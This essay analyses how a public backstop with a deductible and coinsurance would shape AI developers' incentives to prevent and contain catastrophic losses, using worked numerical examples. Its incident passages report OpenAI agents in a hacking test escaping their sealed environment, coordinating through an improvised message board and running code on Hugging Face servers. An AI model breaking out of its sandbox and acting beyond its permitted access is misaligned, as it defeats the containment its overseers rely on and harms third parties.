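# Coinsurance above the deductible: how a public backstop can keep AI developers' incentives alive in very large losses

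## How a public backstop would divide a very large AI loss

Under coinsurance, one party pays the first part of a loss in full and a percentage of every further dollar, while someone else pays the rest. Some governments use a rule of this kind in backstops, which are promises to pay for disasters too large for private insurers. Insurers and policy researchers now want a backstop for catastrophic accidents involving advanced AI. If the government paid everything above a certain level, the company that built the system would lose its financial incentive to stop the loss from growing past that level. Making the company pay a percentage of each further dollar would restore some of that incentive. How much it restores depends on the percentage and on whether the company could pay it.

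### Why the largest losses end up with the government

The companies in question develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. An accident with one of their systems could cost more than insurers would cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the upper limit of commercial insurability at about $20bn. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, draw the line in much the same place. They expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exhausting them. Beyond that they see a class of disaster, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack planned with AI, whose direct losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. (The literature is small. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that sells insurance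 for AI agents, is sole or lead author of a good part of it.)

A developer facing damages on that scale would probably be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all it owes. Damages beyond what it could pay would not deter it.

Besides their size, AI losses are hard to insure because insurers stay solvent by holding many risks that do not go wrong together, and AI risks may well do so. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One defect could therefore produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, bases its case for public money on this risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which CSIS published in September 2026, compares the pattern with terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents.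 CSIS argues that in each of those fields, private insurers agreed to write cover only after a government had taken on the top of the loss.

Governments are already exposed to very large AI losses, whether or not they pass a law creating a backstop. No government can credibly promise to leave victims without relief or to let a critical industry collapse, and companies know this. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". Trout's 2025 article counts several forms of charity besides bailouts, including emergency containment services, aid to victims, and cheap loans or contracts that help the industry recover. The government may have recovered its money after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but the companies at fault still relied on its emergency services and funds.

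One argument for an explicit backstop is that an implicit one already exists and nobody pays for it. A government that commits itself beforehand can charge a premium and attach safety conditions. It may also attract private capital, because insurers will take on more risk if they know where their own exposure stops. The standard example of what happens without such a commitment is the aftermath of the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies, borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, and construction projects stopped until the federal government intervened.

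Not everyone accepts that AI needs a public backstop. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that a dedicated insurance market would develop, as one did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that in that case a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But developers decide how careful to be before any accident, and they take the promise of a backstop into account. The backstop can therefore weaken care for years without paying a claim, and weaker care makes an eventual claim more likely.

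### Layers, shares and schedules

Insurers picture cover for a very large loss as a tower that the loss fills from the bottom. The lowest layer is the **deductible**, or retention, which the developer pays in full. Above it there may be a private layer, which the developer buys from commercial insurers, or an industry layer, which all developers fund together. The top layer is the public layer, which the government pays.

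Layers cut the tower horizontally. A **coinsurance share**, written *c*, cuts it vertically: the developer pays that percentage of each dollar above the deductible, however high the loss climbs. The full rule for how much the developer pays, given a loss of size *L*, is the **payment schedule**, *T(L)*. With a deductible *D* and no private or industry layer in between, it is:

> *T(L)* = *L*, if *L* is no larger than *D*
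>
> *T(L)* = *D* + *c* × (*L* − *D*), if *L* is larger than *D*

The slope of this schedule is the **marginal share**, the fraction of the next dollar of loss that the developer pays. It is one below the deductible and *c* above it, or zero above it if there is no coinsurance. A **cap** limits the developer's total payment for one event or one year, so the marginal share also falls to zero once the payment reaches the cap. When the marginal share is zero, a developer may owe $1 billion and still have no financial stake in whether the loss is $2 billion or $200 billion.

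The developer's stake in the loss matters for two kinds of precaution. **Prevention** makes an accident less likely. **Containment** makes an accident smaller if it happens, and includes whatever the developer does while the accident is under way. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment when the models found a flaw, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the intrusion lasted most of four days. A more secure test environment could have prevented the intrusion, and detecting it and shutting it down on the first day would have contained it. The incident did no substantial harm, but in a more serious one each extra day could add billions to the loss.

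**Moral hazard** is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. The potential hazard grows with the amount of cover. Trout (2025) lists several ways insurers fight it: copayments and deductibles, which leave the customer with part of the risk; premiums based on the individual customer's risk; monitoring; safety conditions; and refusal to pay claims when the customer has broken the terms. A government could use any of these. Coinsurance is unusual among them because it works without anyone having to observe how careful the developer is.

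The same article contains an argument that would make coinsurance largely unnecessary. Trout suggests that a high enough liability limit would create little moral hazard, because a developer already facing a ruinous bill probably wouldn't take more care if the bill could be even larger. Trout offers no measurements there to support this conjecture, which seems more plausible for preventing accidents than for containing them. A company deciding whether to shut down a profitable system during an accident has direct control over the size of the loss, but if its own bill has already reached the limit, it pays no more in damages for keeping the system running.

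### What the AI proposals say about the next dollar

Three proposals describe a public role in some detail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) adapts the layers of US nuclear liability law. Under the CSIS paper's proposal, Congress would prepare a similar structure and introduce it in stages. In the oldest proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), the government would indemnify developers (take over their liability) in return for a compulsory fee.

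| Proposal | Who pays the next dollar at the bottom | In the middle | At the top | Developer's percentage above the deductible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers | AI developers collectively | Government | None set |
| CSIS | Developers and their insurers, to roughly $500m | An industry pool, to the low tens of billions | Federal government | None set |
| Trout's indemnity | Government | Government | Government | None set; the developer pays a fee in advance |

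None of the three specifies a percentage that the developer at fault would pay above its deductible. Each instead has its own way of keeping developers careful.

Trout and colleagues model their proposal on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 statute on nuclear accidents. As they describe it, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500m, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13bn more, and the government provides a further layer above both. They want a comparable structure for AI, in which private money covers losses first and the government absorbs the excess. They label the proportions in their diagram as illustrative. The government layer in the nuclear model is weaker than this summary suggests, because the United States phased out its federal indemnity programme in favour of more sharing within the industry, as Trout's 2025 article records.

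The developer's share of each additional dollar of loss shrinks quickly from one layer to the next. In the bottom layer an insurer pays, and the developer is affected later, through higher premiums or the loss of cover. (A policy would normally carry a deductible, but the proposal does not set one.) In the industry layer the developer at fault pays a fraction, along with competitors who did nothing wrong. The size of that fraction depends on how many firms belong and how they divide the bill, and the proposal settles neither. In the public layer the developer pays nothing. The government could require something in exchange, and the report mentions security requirements, transparency rules and premium contributions. These might make an accident less likely, but none of them changes with the size of the loss once an accident has begun.

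Several proposals would strengthen the middle of the tower. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned and funded by its policyholders, which would enforce safety standards among AI companies and review their incidents. Under shared residual liability, summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), frontier firms would be liable for one another's unpaid damages, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. Catastrophe bonds, the subject of AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), would pass part of the loss to investors. These bonds are expensive because the issuer must hold the full sum in reserve, and Trout and colleagues estimate that they make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. All these proposals raise the size of loss at which public money begins to pay. They leave open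 how much of each further dollar the developer at fault pays, and spreading a loss over competitors or investors tends to reduce that amount. The hope is that peers and insurers will supervise the developer well enough to compensate for this.

CSIS argues that federal money should come above industry capital and never in place of it, so that insurers and developers keep a stake in avoiding the loss. It considers this order more important than the dollar figures, which it credits to the July report. It also wants Congress to wait for better information, because legislators who act before anyone has collected loss data would create "a backstop authorized in the dark". A national database of AI incidents and a map of what businesses cannot insure would therefore come first.

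CSIS first calls for a backstop modelled on TRIA, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, but later recommends the nuclear layers instead, citing evidence that the terrorism programme has created moral hazard. Yet of the two, only the terrorism programme makes insurers pay a percentage of losses above their deductible. By switching models, CSIS drops the feature that would keep private money at risk in the public layer.

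CSIS is more useful on how to agree on *L*, which any payment schedule requires. A reactor accident happens in one place and has a known operator, but a defect in a widely used AI model might cause thousands of separate losses in businesses that its developer has never dealt with. Somebody must decide whether these losses are one event, which of them count, and how to split the retention between the developer and the companies that use its model. CSIS wants the statute to define the kind of failure that qualifies, set a threshold for the combined loss and name an official to certify it. It cites the drug company Merck, whose dispute with its insurers over a claim of roughly $1.4bn from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was settled only in January 2024.

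The 2024 indemnity programme avoids much of this by having no layers. Developers of models above a certain threshold of computing power would have to join. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would bear the loss if a covered disaster followed. The fee, which is meant to rise with the risk, would provide the whole incentive. An agency would estimate the risk by regularly surveying experts, including the developers, with questions such as how likely a model of a given size is to cause a given disaster within a given time. Respondents would earn money under a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Honesty is each respondent's best strategy if most of the others are honest too. Because developers have an obvious motive to understate the danger, Trout suggests that the agency ignore a developer's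 own answer when setting that developer's fee, and survey far more independent experts than developers.

A developer pays an advance fee even if the disaster it risks would be too large for it to pay for, or would leave nobody to collect. A percentage charged afterwards lacks this advantage, since even ten per cent of such a loss may be more than the developer can pay. But the fee has to reflect how careful the developer is. Trout complains that the old nuclear indemnity fees simply multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, which rewarded operators for building smaller plants but not for any other kind of care. An AI fee based mostly on computing power would invite the same complaint, unless the survey could tell a careful developer from a careless one at the same scale. The fee also comes too early to affect containment directly. Once the developer has paid the fee for a training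 run, a larger accident costs it nothing more under the programme, except perhaps through a higher fee on its next model. A government could charge both a fee beforehand and a percentage afterwards.

Coinsurance does appear in writing close to these proposals. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, has asked the US Treasury to seek a federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk. FDD (2026) lists coinsurance among the terms the programme should define but doesn't suggest a number. In an essay about AI, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain the terrorism programme's deductible and coinsurance, but what they want to copy is its yearly exercise in which insurers estimate the cost of an imagined attack. In both cases an insurer would pay the percentage, and an insurer can influence the people who create the risk but does not run their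 systems.

### A running example

No proposal specifies a developer's percentage, so the figures used here to show its effect are invented. Suppose that a developer faces a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $50bn, that the law holds it liable for the whole amount, and that the government backs it directly, with no private or industry layer in between. The deductible is $1bn and the developer's coinsurance share above it is 10%. Where the discussion includes a cap, it limits the developer's total payment to $10bn. The 1% is not a forecast. The loss is set at $50bn because that is well above what commercial insurers could be expected to cover.

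With the deductible alone, the developer pays $1bn of the $50bn loss and the government pays $49bn. With coinsurance, the developer also pays a tenth of the remaining $49bn, which brings its total to $5.9bn and leaves the government with $44.1bn. The developer therefore pays ten cents of each additional dollar of loss above the deductible, instead of nothing. The $10bn cap does not affect an accident of this size, because the developer's payment reaches it only when the loss reaches $91bn. The government pays all losses above that amount.

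## What a deductible does to a developer's incentives

A deductible gives a developer some incentive to prevent an accident, because avoiding it saves the whole deductible, though $1bn is small beside a $50bn loss. Once the loss exceeds the deductible, however, the developer has no marginal incentive to limit further losses, which is the usual objection to deductibles.

### Prevention and containment in one model

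Let the developer spend *x* a year on prevention and *y* on containment. The yearly chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and the loss from an accident, *L(y)*, falls as *y* rises. Each further dollar achieves a little less than the one before. Society as a whole bears the cost of the precautions and of the accidents, so the best combination of *x* and *y* is the one that minimises this sum:

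> *x* + *y* + *p(x)* × *L(y)*

At the minimum, the last dollar that goes into either precaution saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Write *p′(x)* for the change in the chance of an accident when the developer spends one more dollar on prevention, and *L′(y)* for the change in the loss when it spends one more on containment. Both are negative, and the two conditions are:

> Prevention: −*p′(x)* × *L(y)* = 1
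>
> Containment: −*p(x)* × *L′(y)* = 1

Now let the government pay everything above a deductible *D*, and suppose that the loss exceeds *D* whatever the developer does. The developer minimises a different sum:

> *x* + *y* + *p(x)* × *D*

The developer spends on prevention until −*p′(x)* × *D* = 1, which is society's condition with *D* in place of the loss. It therefore spends as much on prevention as it would if the accident could never cost more than *D*. A dollar spent on containment adds a dollar to the developer's total cost and reduces no other part of it, so the developer spends nothing on containment. A flat premium for the backstop would change neither result.

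In the running example the chance of an accident is 1% a year, the loss is $50bn and the deductible is $1bn.

| Change | Worth to society, per year | Worth to the developer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance, from 1% to 0.5% | $250m | $5m |
| Cut the loss from $50bn to $30bn | $200m | Nothing |

The developer would turn down a prevention measure that cost $6m a year and saved society $250m, and it would reject the containment measure however little it cost.

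In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) worked out this model for judgment-proof firms. In their example, a firm has assets of 100. If it lets the chance of a harm of 120 rise from 10% to 20%, the expected loss rises by 12 and the firm's expected bill rises by 10. If it instead lets the harm rise from 120 to 240 while the chance stays at 10%, the expected loss again rises by 12, but the firm's expected bill does not change.

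A firm that can pay at most $1bn and a firm whose government pays everything above $1bn pay the same amount for any given loss, so the same mathematics applies to both. Victims are much better off in the second case. A backstop with a $1bn deductible therefore gives a developer that could have paid $10bn the same incentives as one that has only $1bn.

### Where the claim holds exactly

The derivation assumed that the loss stays above the deductible whatever the developer does. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, drop that assumption and let the firm choose enough containment to bring the loss below the most it can pay. The firm then either takes the best level of both precautions or spends nothing on containment. It never chooses a level in between, because containment that leaves the loss above the most the firm can pay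 costs money without reducing what the firm pays for the loss.

Let *x₁* and *y₁* be the levels that are best for society, and *x₂* the prevention that the developer would choose if it gave up on containment. It takes the best care only if:

> *x₁* + *y₁* + *p(x₁)* × *L(y₁)* ≤ *x₂* + *p(x₂)* × *D*

Suppose the developer in the running example could buy monitoring and shutdown tools good enough to turn a $50bn accident into an $800m one. At a 1% chance of an accident, the tools would be worth $492m a year to society. They would be worth only $2m a year to the developer, which would pay $800m instead of $1bn if an accident happened. The developer therefore gains nothing from a measure that shrinks a loss but leaves it above the deductible, and if the measure brings the loss below the deductible, the developer gains only the part of the reduction below that threshold.

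Suppose the deductible is higher, at $10bn, and the tools cost $100m a year and would reduce the loss from an accident from $50bn to $8bn. They would save society $420m a year but the developer only $20m, so the developer doesn't buy them. An accident then costs the developer $10bn instead of $8bn, so it spends more on prevention than it would if it had the tools. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect and describe the result as too much precaution. The developer does spend more on prevention than it would under the best combination of tools and prevention, but it still spends too little given that, without the tools, an accident costs $50bn.

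Both papers assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Their preferred remedy is a negligence rule, under which a firm that has taken the required care owes nothing. In the running example, a developer that met the standard would avoid its whole expected bill of $10m a year, so the rule could persuade it to spend about that much more each year on care, including containment. That is better than no extra spending, but far less than the $200m that the containment measure is worth. A court would also have to know what counts as adequate containment of an AI accident.

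### Rare huge accidents in place of smaller, more frequent ones

Besides choosing how much to spend, a developer chooses what kind of system to build, and some designs make accidents less likely but larger. A customer with a deductible will look for whatever makes a loss above the deductible least likely, and will accept much larger losses in exchange. The Harvard economist Zeckhauser (1995), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, calls this problem "distribution distortion" and distinguishes it from the more familiar kind of moral hazard, in which insured people simply make less effort.

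Suppose a developer with a $1bn deductible can run its model either as many separate copies, which fail fairly often but do limited damage each time, or as one shared system behind a stronger barrier, which fails less often but everywhere at once. The figures are again invented.

| Design | Chance per year | Loss | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | 2% | $2bn | $40m | $20m |
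| Shared system | 1% | $50bn | $500m | $10m |

The developer prefers the shared system because it saves the developer $10m a year, even though it costs everyone together an extra $460m. The developer need not be reckless to prefer it, and may believe it is safer because it will have half as many accidents.

Without the backstop, a developer able to pay $10bn would have chosen the separate copies, because the shared system would have cost it an expected $100m a year and the copies only $40m. The bad choice here is therefore caused by the backstop rather than by the limit on the developer's wealth. A deductible of more than $4bn would make the developer choose the copies again, because at $4bn both designs have an expected cost to it of $40m a year.

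In Zeckhauser's example, a company owns a contaminated waste site. Cleaning it up costs 100. Leaving it alone carries a 20% chance of a leak that costs 1,000, for an expected cost of 200, so the company ought to clean up. But its insurance has a deductible of 200 and a 10% copayment above that, and the policy is unlikely to pay for cleaning up a site that has not leaked. A leak would cost the company 280, or 56 in expectation, so it leaves the site alone. The company makes the wrong choice despite the copayment because it would pay for all of the clean-up but only part of the leak. The copayment would have to exceed 37.5% to change its decision.

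How much harm a deductible does depends on how far the customer can alter the size of the loss. In one of Zeckhauser's calculations, cautious customers choose between two patterns of loss under six different arrangements. Only the deductible leads them to pick the pattern with the higher average loss, and it ranks fifth, ahead of having no insurance. But the best arrangement lowers their total burden by only about 6%. In a second calculation, customers can reduce the size of the loss through effort, and a deductible all but eliminates that effort. Switching to the best of the other simple plans gains less than 1%, because even the ideal amount of effort would shrink the loss by less than 3%. A developer that can turn a $50bn accident into a $30bn one has far more control over the loss than Zeckhauser's customers, so a deductible wastes correspondingly more of its ability to reduce the loss.

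Similar trades occur outside formal insurance. Zeckhauser's cases include Nick Leeson, who had lost a great deal of money as a trader at Barings Bank and bet more to try to win it back. They also include the shipping line Cunard, which sent the QE2 to sea with its refit unfinished when cancelling the voyage would have been much cheaper. The people making such decisions often have a personal deductible too, because a manager can lose a job only once. A $200m disaster may be hardly worse for the manager than a $100m one.

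### When the accident has already begun

Before an accident, containment that would reduce the loss from $50bn to $30bn is worth only $200m a year to society, because the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year. Once the accident is under way, the same reduction is worth the full $20bn to society, but still nothing to a developer that has used up its deductible.

Suppose the damage grows by $5bn a day. The developer uses up its deductible in about five hours. After that, each day of delay in shutting the system down adds $5bn to the government's bill. If the developer did shut it down, it would lose revenue and customers' goodwill, and might face claims for interrupted service. If its only reason to shut down were to limit the damages it owed, it would keep the system running.

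In practice, the developer would rarely know within the first five hours that a $50bn accident had begun. Zeckhauser describes a manufacturer with weak evidence that its product is dangerous, which can withdraw the product and take a certain but limited loss, or wait and risk a catastrophe. Suppose an alarm has a one in twenty chance of being the start of the $50bn accident, and shutting down to investigate would cost $100m. Stopping is worth an expected $2.5bn to society but only $50m to the developer, so the developer carries on. The deductible gives the developer the strongest incentive to stop at the start, when it knows least. By the time the evidence is conclusive, the damage may have passed the $1bn deductible, and the developer then has no financial reason to stop.

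OpenAI faced a decision of this kind before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the people on call decided that the test did not need to stop. An internal team had noticed the message board a month earlier. The intrusion followed in July, when the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

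No backstop existed, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so the episode can't show what a deductible does. It does show that the decision falls to staff on call, who are unlikely to calculate the company's marginal share at a weekend (27 June was a Saturday). Financial incentives affect them indirectly, through the monitoring the company has paid for, the thresholds it has set and the authority it has given them to halt a profitable or urgent run. These are containment spending (*y* in the model), and the company decides most of it before the accident. A developer that expects to pay nothing above its deductible has little financial reason to spend on containment.

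### The case for a large deductible

Economic theory strongly supports deductibles when the customer's care affects whether an accident happens but not how large it is. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that the best insurance contract in that case is a deductible with full cover above it. This is the most important of the relevant results that Parra and Winter survey in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (2023). The customer needs to bear some of the loss from an accident so that it has a reason to take care. Making it also bear part of the variation in size would expose it to more risk without any benefit, because it can't control that variation.

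Raising the deductible can also lead a developer to spend much more on prevention. If doubling that spending always halves the chance of an accident, and $10m a year brings the chance down to the 1% in the running example, then the amount the developer chooses to spend rises with the square root of the deductible. The loss is $50bn in every row, and the last row, where the developer pays all of it, shows the best that prevention alone can do.

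| Deductible | Spending on prevention | Chance of an accident | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $10m | 1% | $510m |
| $10bn | $32m | 0.32% | $190m |
| $50bn | $71m | 0.14% | $141m |

Going from $1bn to $10bn achieves almost nine-tenths of the possible improvement, though the developer still pays only a fifth of the loss. The exact figures depend on the assumption about doubling and halving. The general pattern depends only on diminishing returns, which are common enough in safety work. So the fact that a $10bn deductible makes the developer feel only 20% of the loss does not mean that it gets only 20% of the prevention. (Whether the developer could actually pay $10bn is a separate problem.)

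A deductible is also simple. An insurer doesn't have to spend money checking small claims. In a very large loss, the developer and the government only have to agree that the damage has passed the deductible to work out what the developer owes. If the developer owed a percentage of the loss instead, they would have a reason to argue over every further billion. Avoiding that argument is a considerable advantage, because it is hard to decide which of thousands of scattered losses came from one AI failure. The government would still have to add up the claims to pay the victims, but the developer would not be contesting the total.

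Trout and colleagues similarly say their layered scheme would not let the industry "off the hook for rigorous risk management". The claim is reasonable for prevention, particularly if the private layers are thick, but it does not hold for containment once a loss has reached the public layer.

Parra and Winter also cover the opposite case, in which care affects the size of the loss but not whether it happens. The best contract then reverses the usual deductible, covering small losses in full and making the customer pay only when the loss exceeds some critical size. They acknowledge that nobody sells insurance like that, and conclude only that deductibles are a poor tool for encouraging this kind of care.

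A developer has more at stake than damages, as defenders of deductibles might point out. Zeckhauser remarks that moral hazard is worse for warehouses, which burn at night, than for light planes, whose crashes kill their pilots. An AI company that causes a disaster could lose customers, staff and its freedom to operate. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Sabin reports, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents. Such losses add to the reward for prevention, just as a bigger deductible would. But they help with containment only if they keep growing as the damage grows. If a company expects a $5bn accident to put it out of business, it has nothing more to lose when the damage reaches $50bn.

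Higher premiums after an accident have much the same limitation. In the standard theory that Parra and Winter describe, an accident raises a customer's future premiums only because insurers learn from it that the customer is a worse risk than they thought. Zeckhauser doubts that they learn much from the size of a catastrophe. The damage from an oil spill depends heavily on the weather and the distance to shore, so insurers may learn more about a company from the fact that it had a spill than from how much coastline the spill ruined. Insurers who reason this way will raise premiums after any accident, but not much more after a big one. They could investigate how quickly a developer responded and charge more for a slow response, but that incentive would come from observing the developer's care, not from the deductible.

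### Which AI precautions only prevent accidents

Holmström's condition is that the developer controls whether an accident happens but not how large it is. Some decisions about AI systems come close to meeting this condition. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withholding a model prevents every accident, large or small, that would have followed its release, and a large deductible gives a developer a good reason to withhold it. Accidents can still happen inside the company, where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

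Staged release both helps prevent accidents and helps contain them. Google limited its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected users at first, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. With fewer users, fewer people might misuse the model or come across a dangerous fault, and a fault can damage fewer systems before somebody notices it. For a single precaution that reduces both the likelihood and the size of a loss, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that a firm whose loss stays above its ceiling takes some care, but too little. In that case, the deductible gives the developer a reduced incentive to make an accident less likely and no incentive to make it smaller.

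Rate limits, which restrict how much work a customer or an AI agent can do in a given time, lean further towards containment. They may deter an attacker who needs a lot of computing, but they mainly slow the damage, so an agent that has gone wrong takes a day to do what it might have done in an hour. They also inconvenience paying customers every day. The developer bears all of that burden, and if the loss would have passed the deductible anyway, it gains nothing from slowing it.

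A recall is containment almost by definition, since the model is already in use and may already be doing harm. Developers can recall models that they run on their own servers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it would have to disable them for all customers. Fable 5, one of its most capable products, was unavailable for nearly three weeks before returning on 1 July, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*.

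Anthropic did not choose this recall and disputed the reason for it, saying that the weaknesses one technique had exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. A developer considering a voluntary recall would have to weigh a similar interruption to its business against avoiding damages that it would pay only up to the deductible. A government that learns of the danger in time can order a recall instead of paying for the incentive. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither an order nor an incentive can recall the model, because other people hold copies.

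Governments and victims often depend on the developer to tell them what happened, so fast disclosure also helps contain the loss. For example, people who know that an intruder has their passwords can change them. OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion in pieces. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that by 30 July the company had disclosed that the same agent had also entered four other public services. Victims who are warned may also sue. While the loss is below the deductible, the developer pays any extra claims in full, so it may be tempted to keep quiet. Above the deductible, it no longer pays those claims and loses that reason for silence. But it also has no financial reason to warn victims quickly, and it may still keep quiet to avoid embarrassment.

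## What a proportional share above the deductible adds

If a developer pays ten cents of every dollar of loss above its deductible, it has a financial incentive to slow down a damaging system, recall it or warn the people it may harm. This incentive is weak, because the government saves ninety cents of every dollar of loss the developer prevents. Coinsurance also strengthens the developer's incentive to prevent the accident.

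### The two-precaution model with a percentage added

With coinsurance, the developer's payment for a loss above the deductible is *T(L)* = *D* + *c* × (*L* − *D*). It therefore chooses its spending on prevention, *x*, and on containment, *y*, to minimise:

> *x* + *y* + *p(x)* × [*D* + *c* × (*L(y)* − *D*)]

At the minimum, two conditions hold:

> Prevention: −*p′(x)* × [*D* + *c* × (*L(y)* − *D*)] = 1
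>
> Containment: −*p(x)* × *c* × *L′(y)* = 1

The developer therefore spends on prevention as if the accident would cost only *D* + *c* × (*L* − *D*), which is $5.9bn in the running example. Its condition for containment spending is the same as society's, except that the reduction in expected loss is multiplied by *c*. A developer with a 10% share thus stops spending on containment when the last dollar saves $10 of expected loss rather than $1.

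| Change | Worth to society, per year | Worth to the developer with the deductible alone | Worth to the developer with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance, from 1% to 0.5% | $250m | $5m | $29.5m |
| Cut the loss from $50bn to $30bn | $200m | Nothing | $20m |
| Run separate copies instead of one shared system | $460m | −$10m | $37m |

With the 10% share, the developer buys the $6m prevention measure it had turned down. It still rejects any containment measure that would cut the loss to $30bn but costs more than $20m a year, although society would gain from paying up to $200m. The 10% share therefore restores only a tenth of the incentive for containment.

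The gain in prevention is larger than the percentage suggests, because the developer also pays the full deductible. Its bill rises from 2% of the loss to 11.8%. If doubling prevention spending always halves the chance of an accident, as in the earlier comparison of deductibles, the developer raises its spending from $10m to about $24m a year and the chance falls from 1% to about 0.41%. Prevention spending and expected losses together fall from $510m to about $230m a year, which is three-quarters of the largest reduction that prevention could achieve. A plain deductible of $5.9bn would have the same effect on prevention, but it would affect containment only if the developer could bring the loss below $5.9bn.

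Coinsurance also reverses the developer's choice between the two designs. The separate copies now cost it an expected $22m a year and the shared system $59m, so it picks the copies. A share of just over 2% would have been enough to change its choice. This assumes both designs cost the same to build and run. If the copies cost an extra $50m a year, society would still gain $410m from them, but the developer would save only $37m in expected payments, so it would go back to the shared system.

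### Ten cents on the dollar during an accident

If damage grows by $5bn a day, a developer that has used up its deductible and owes 10% of further losses pays $500m for each day it delays shutting the system down. The system would have to bring in more than $180bn a year for lost sales alone to outweigh that. The incentive is much less reliable in a slow accident. If damage grows by $100m a day, the developer pays $10m a day, which is less than it would lose by shutting down a product that earns $4bn a year, or about $11m a day.

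Coinsurance can also change how a developer responds to an ambiguous alarm. With the deductible alone, a one in twenty chance of the $50bn accident would not make it spend $100m to shut the system down and investigate. With the 10% share added, stopping is worth $295m to the developer, so it stops. If the chance were only one in a hundred, stopping would be worth $500m to society but $59m to the developer, so it would keep the system running.

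A proportional share has a mixed effect on disclosure. A developer that pays 10% of the damage above the deductible saves money when a prompt warning lets people protect themselves. But it also pays 10% of any extra claims the warning leads to, whereas under a plain deductible it would pay nothing above that amount. A legal duty to report incidents would address this problem better than a financial incentive.

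### Why an insurance contract would include a percentage

Economists first worked out what a good insurance contract looks like without considering moral hazard. Arrow's *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (1963) took losses as given and proved that a customer who dislikes risk does best with full cover above a deductible, provided the insurer charges the same premium for any two policies with the same expected payout. Suppose a policy pays something towards a mild loss but leaves the customer poorer after a severe one. The customer can move a little cover from the mild loss to the severe one for the same premium, and prefers the result. Once no such move is left, the customer's wealth never falls below a fixed floor, which is what a deductible with full cover above it guarantees. If the customer also had to pay a percentage of losses above the deductible, it would pay the most after the largest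 losses, when it was least able to.

Arrow proved a second result, which he credited to Karl Borch. If the insurer also dislikes risk, the two parties should split each additional dollar of loss, and the party that dislikes risk less should take the larger share. So coinsurance can be worthwhile even when nobody can influence the loss, because it spreads the risk.

A different reason for partial cover is its effect on how careful the customer is. Parra and Winter show that when the insurer cannot see this care, full cover is never the best contract. Suppose a fully covered customer loses a very small part of the cover. The added risk hardly bothers someone who was bearing none, but it makes the customer slightly more careful, which lowers the expected loss. Similar reasoning rules out having no cover at all.

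Neither argument settles whether the customer's part should be a deductible or a percentage. The model in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) can't settle it either, because every accident in the model causes the same loss. A customer who pays $1m of a $10m loss could have a $1m deductible or a 10% share, and the two contracts differ only if the loss could be another amount.

Holmström (1979) allowed the size of the loss to vary. His case for a deductible alone holds only if the insurer is indifferent to risk and care changes only the chance of an accident. If care also reduces the size of the loss, under the best contract the customer pays a deductible plus an amount that depends on the loss. That amount usually rises with the loss, because a larger loss is usually stronger evidence that the customer was careless. An AI developer can affect both the chance and the size of a loss,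 so this combination suits it better than the pure deductible or its near-opposite, each of which assumes that care affects only one of them.

This theory does not require the further payment to be the same percentage of every dollar. A constant *c* is a simplification that makes the schedule easy to write into a statute and easy for developers to understand.

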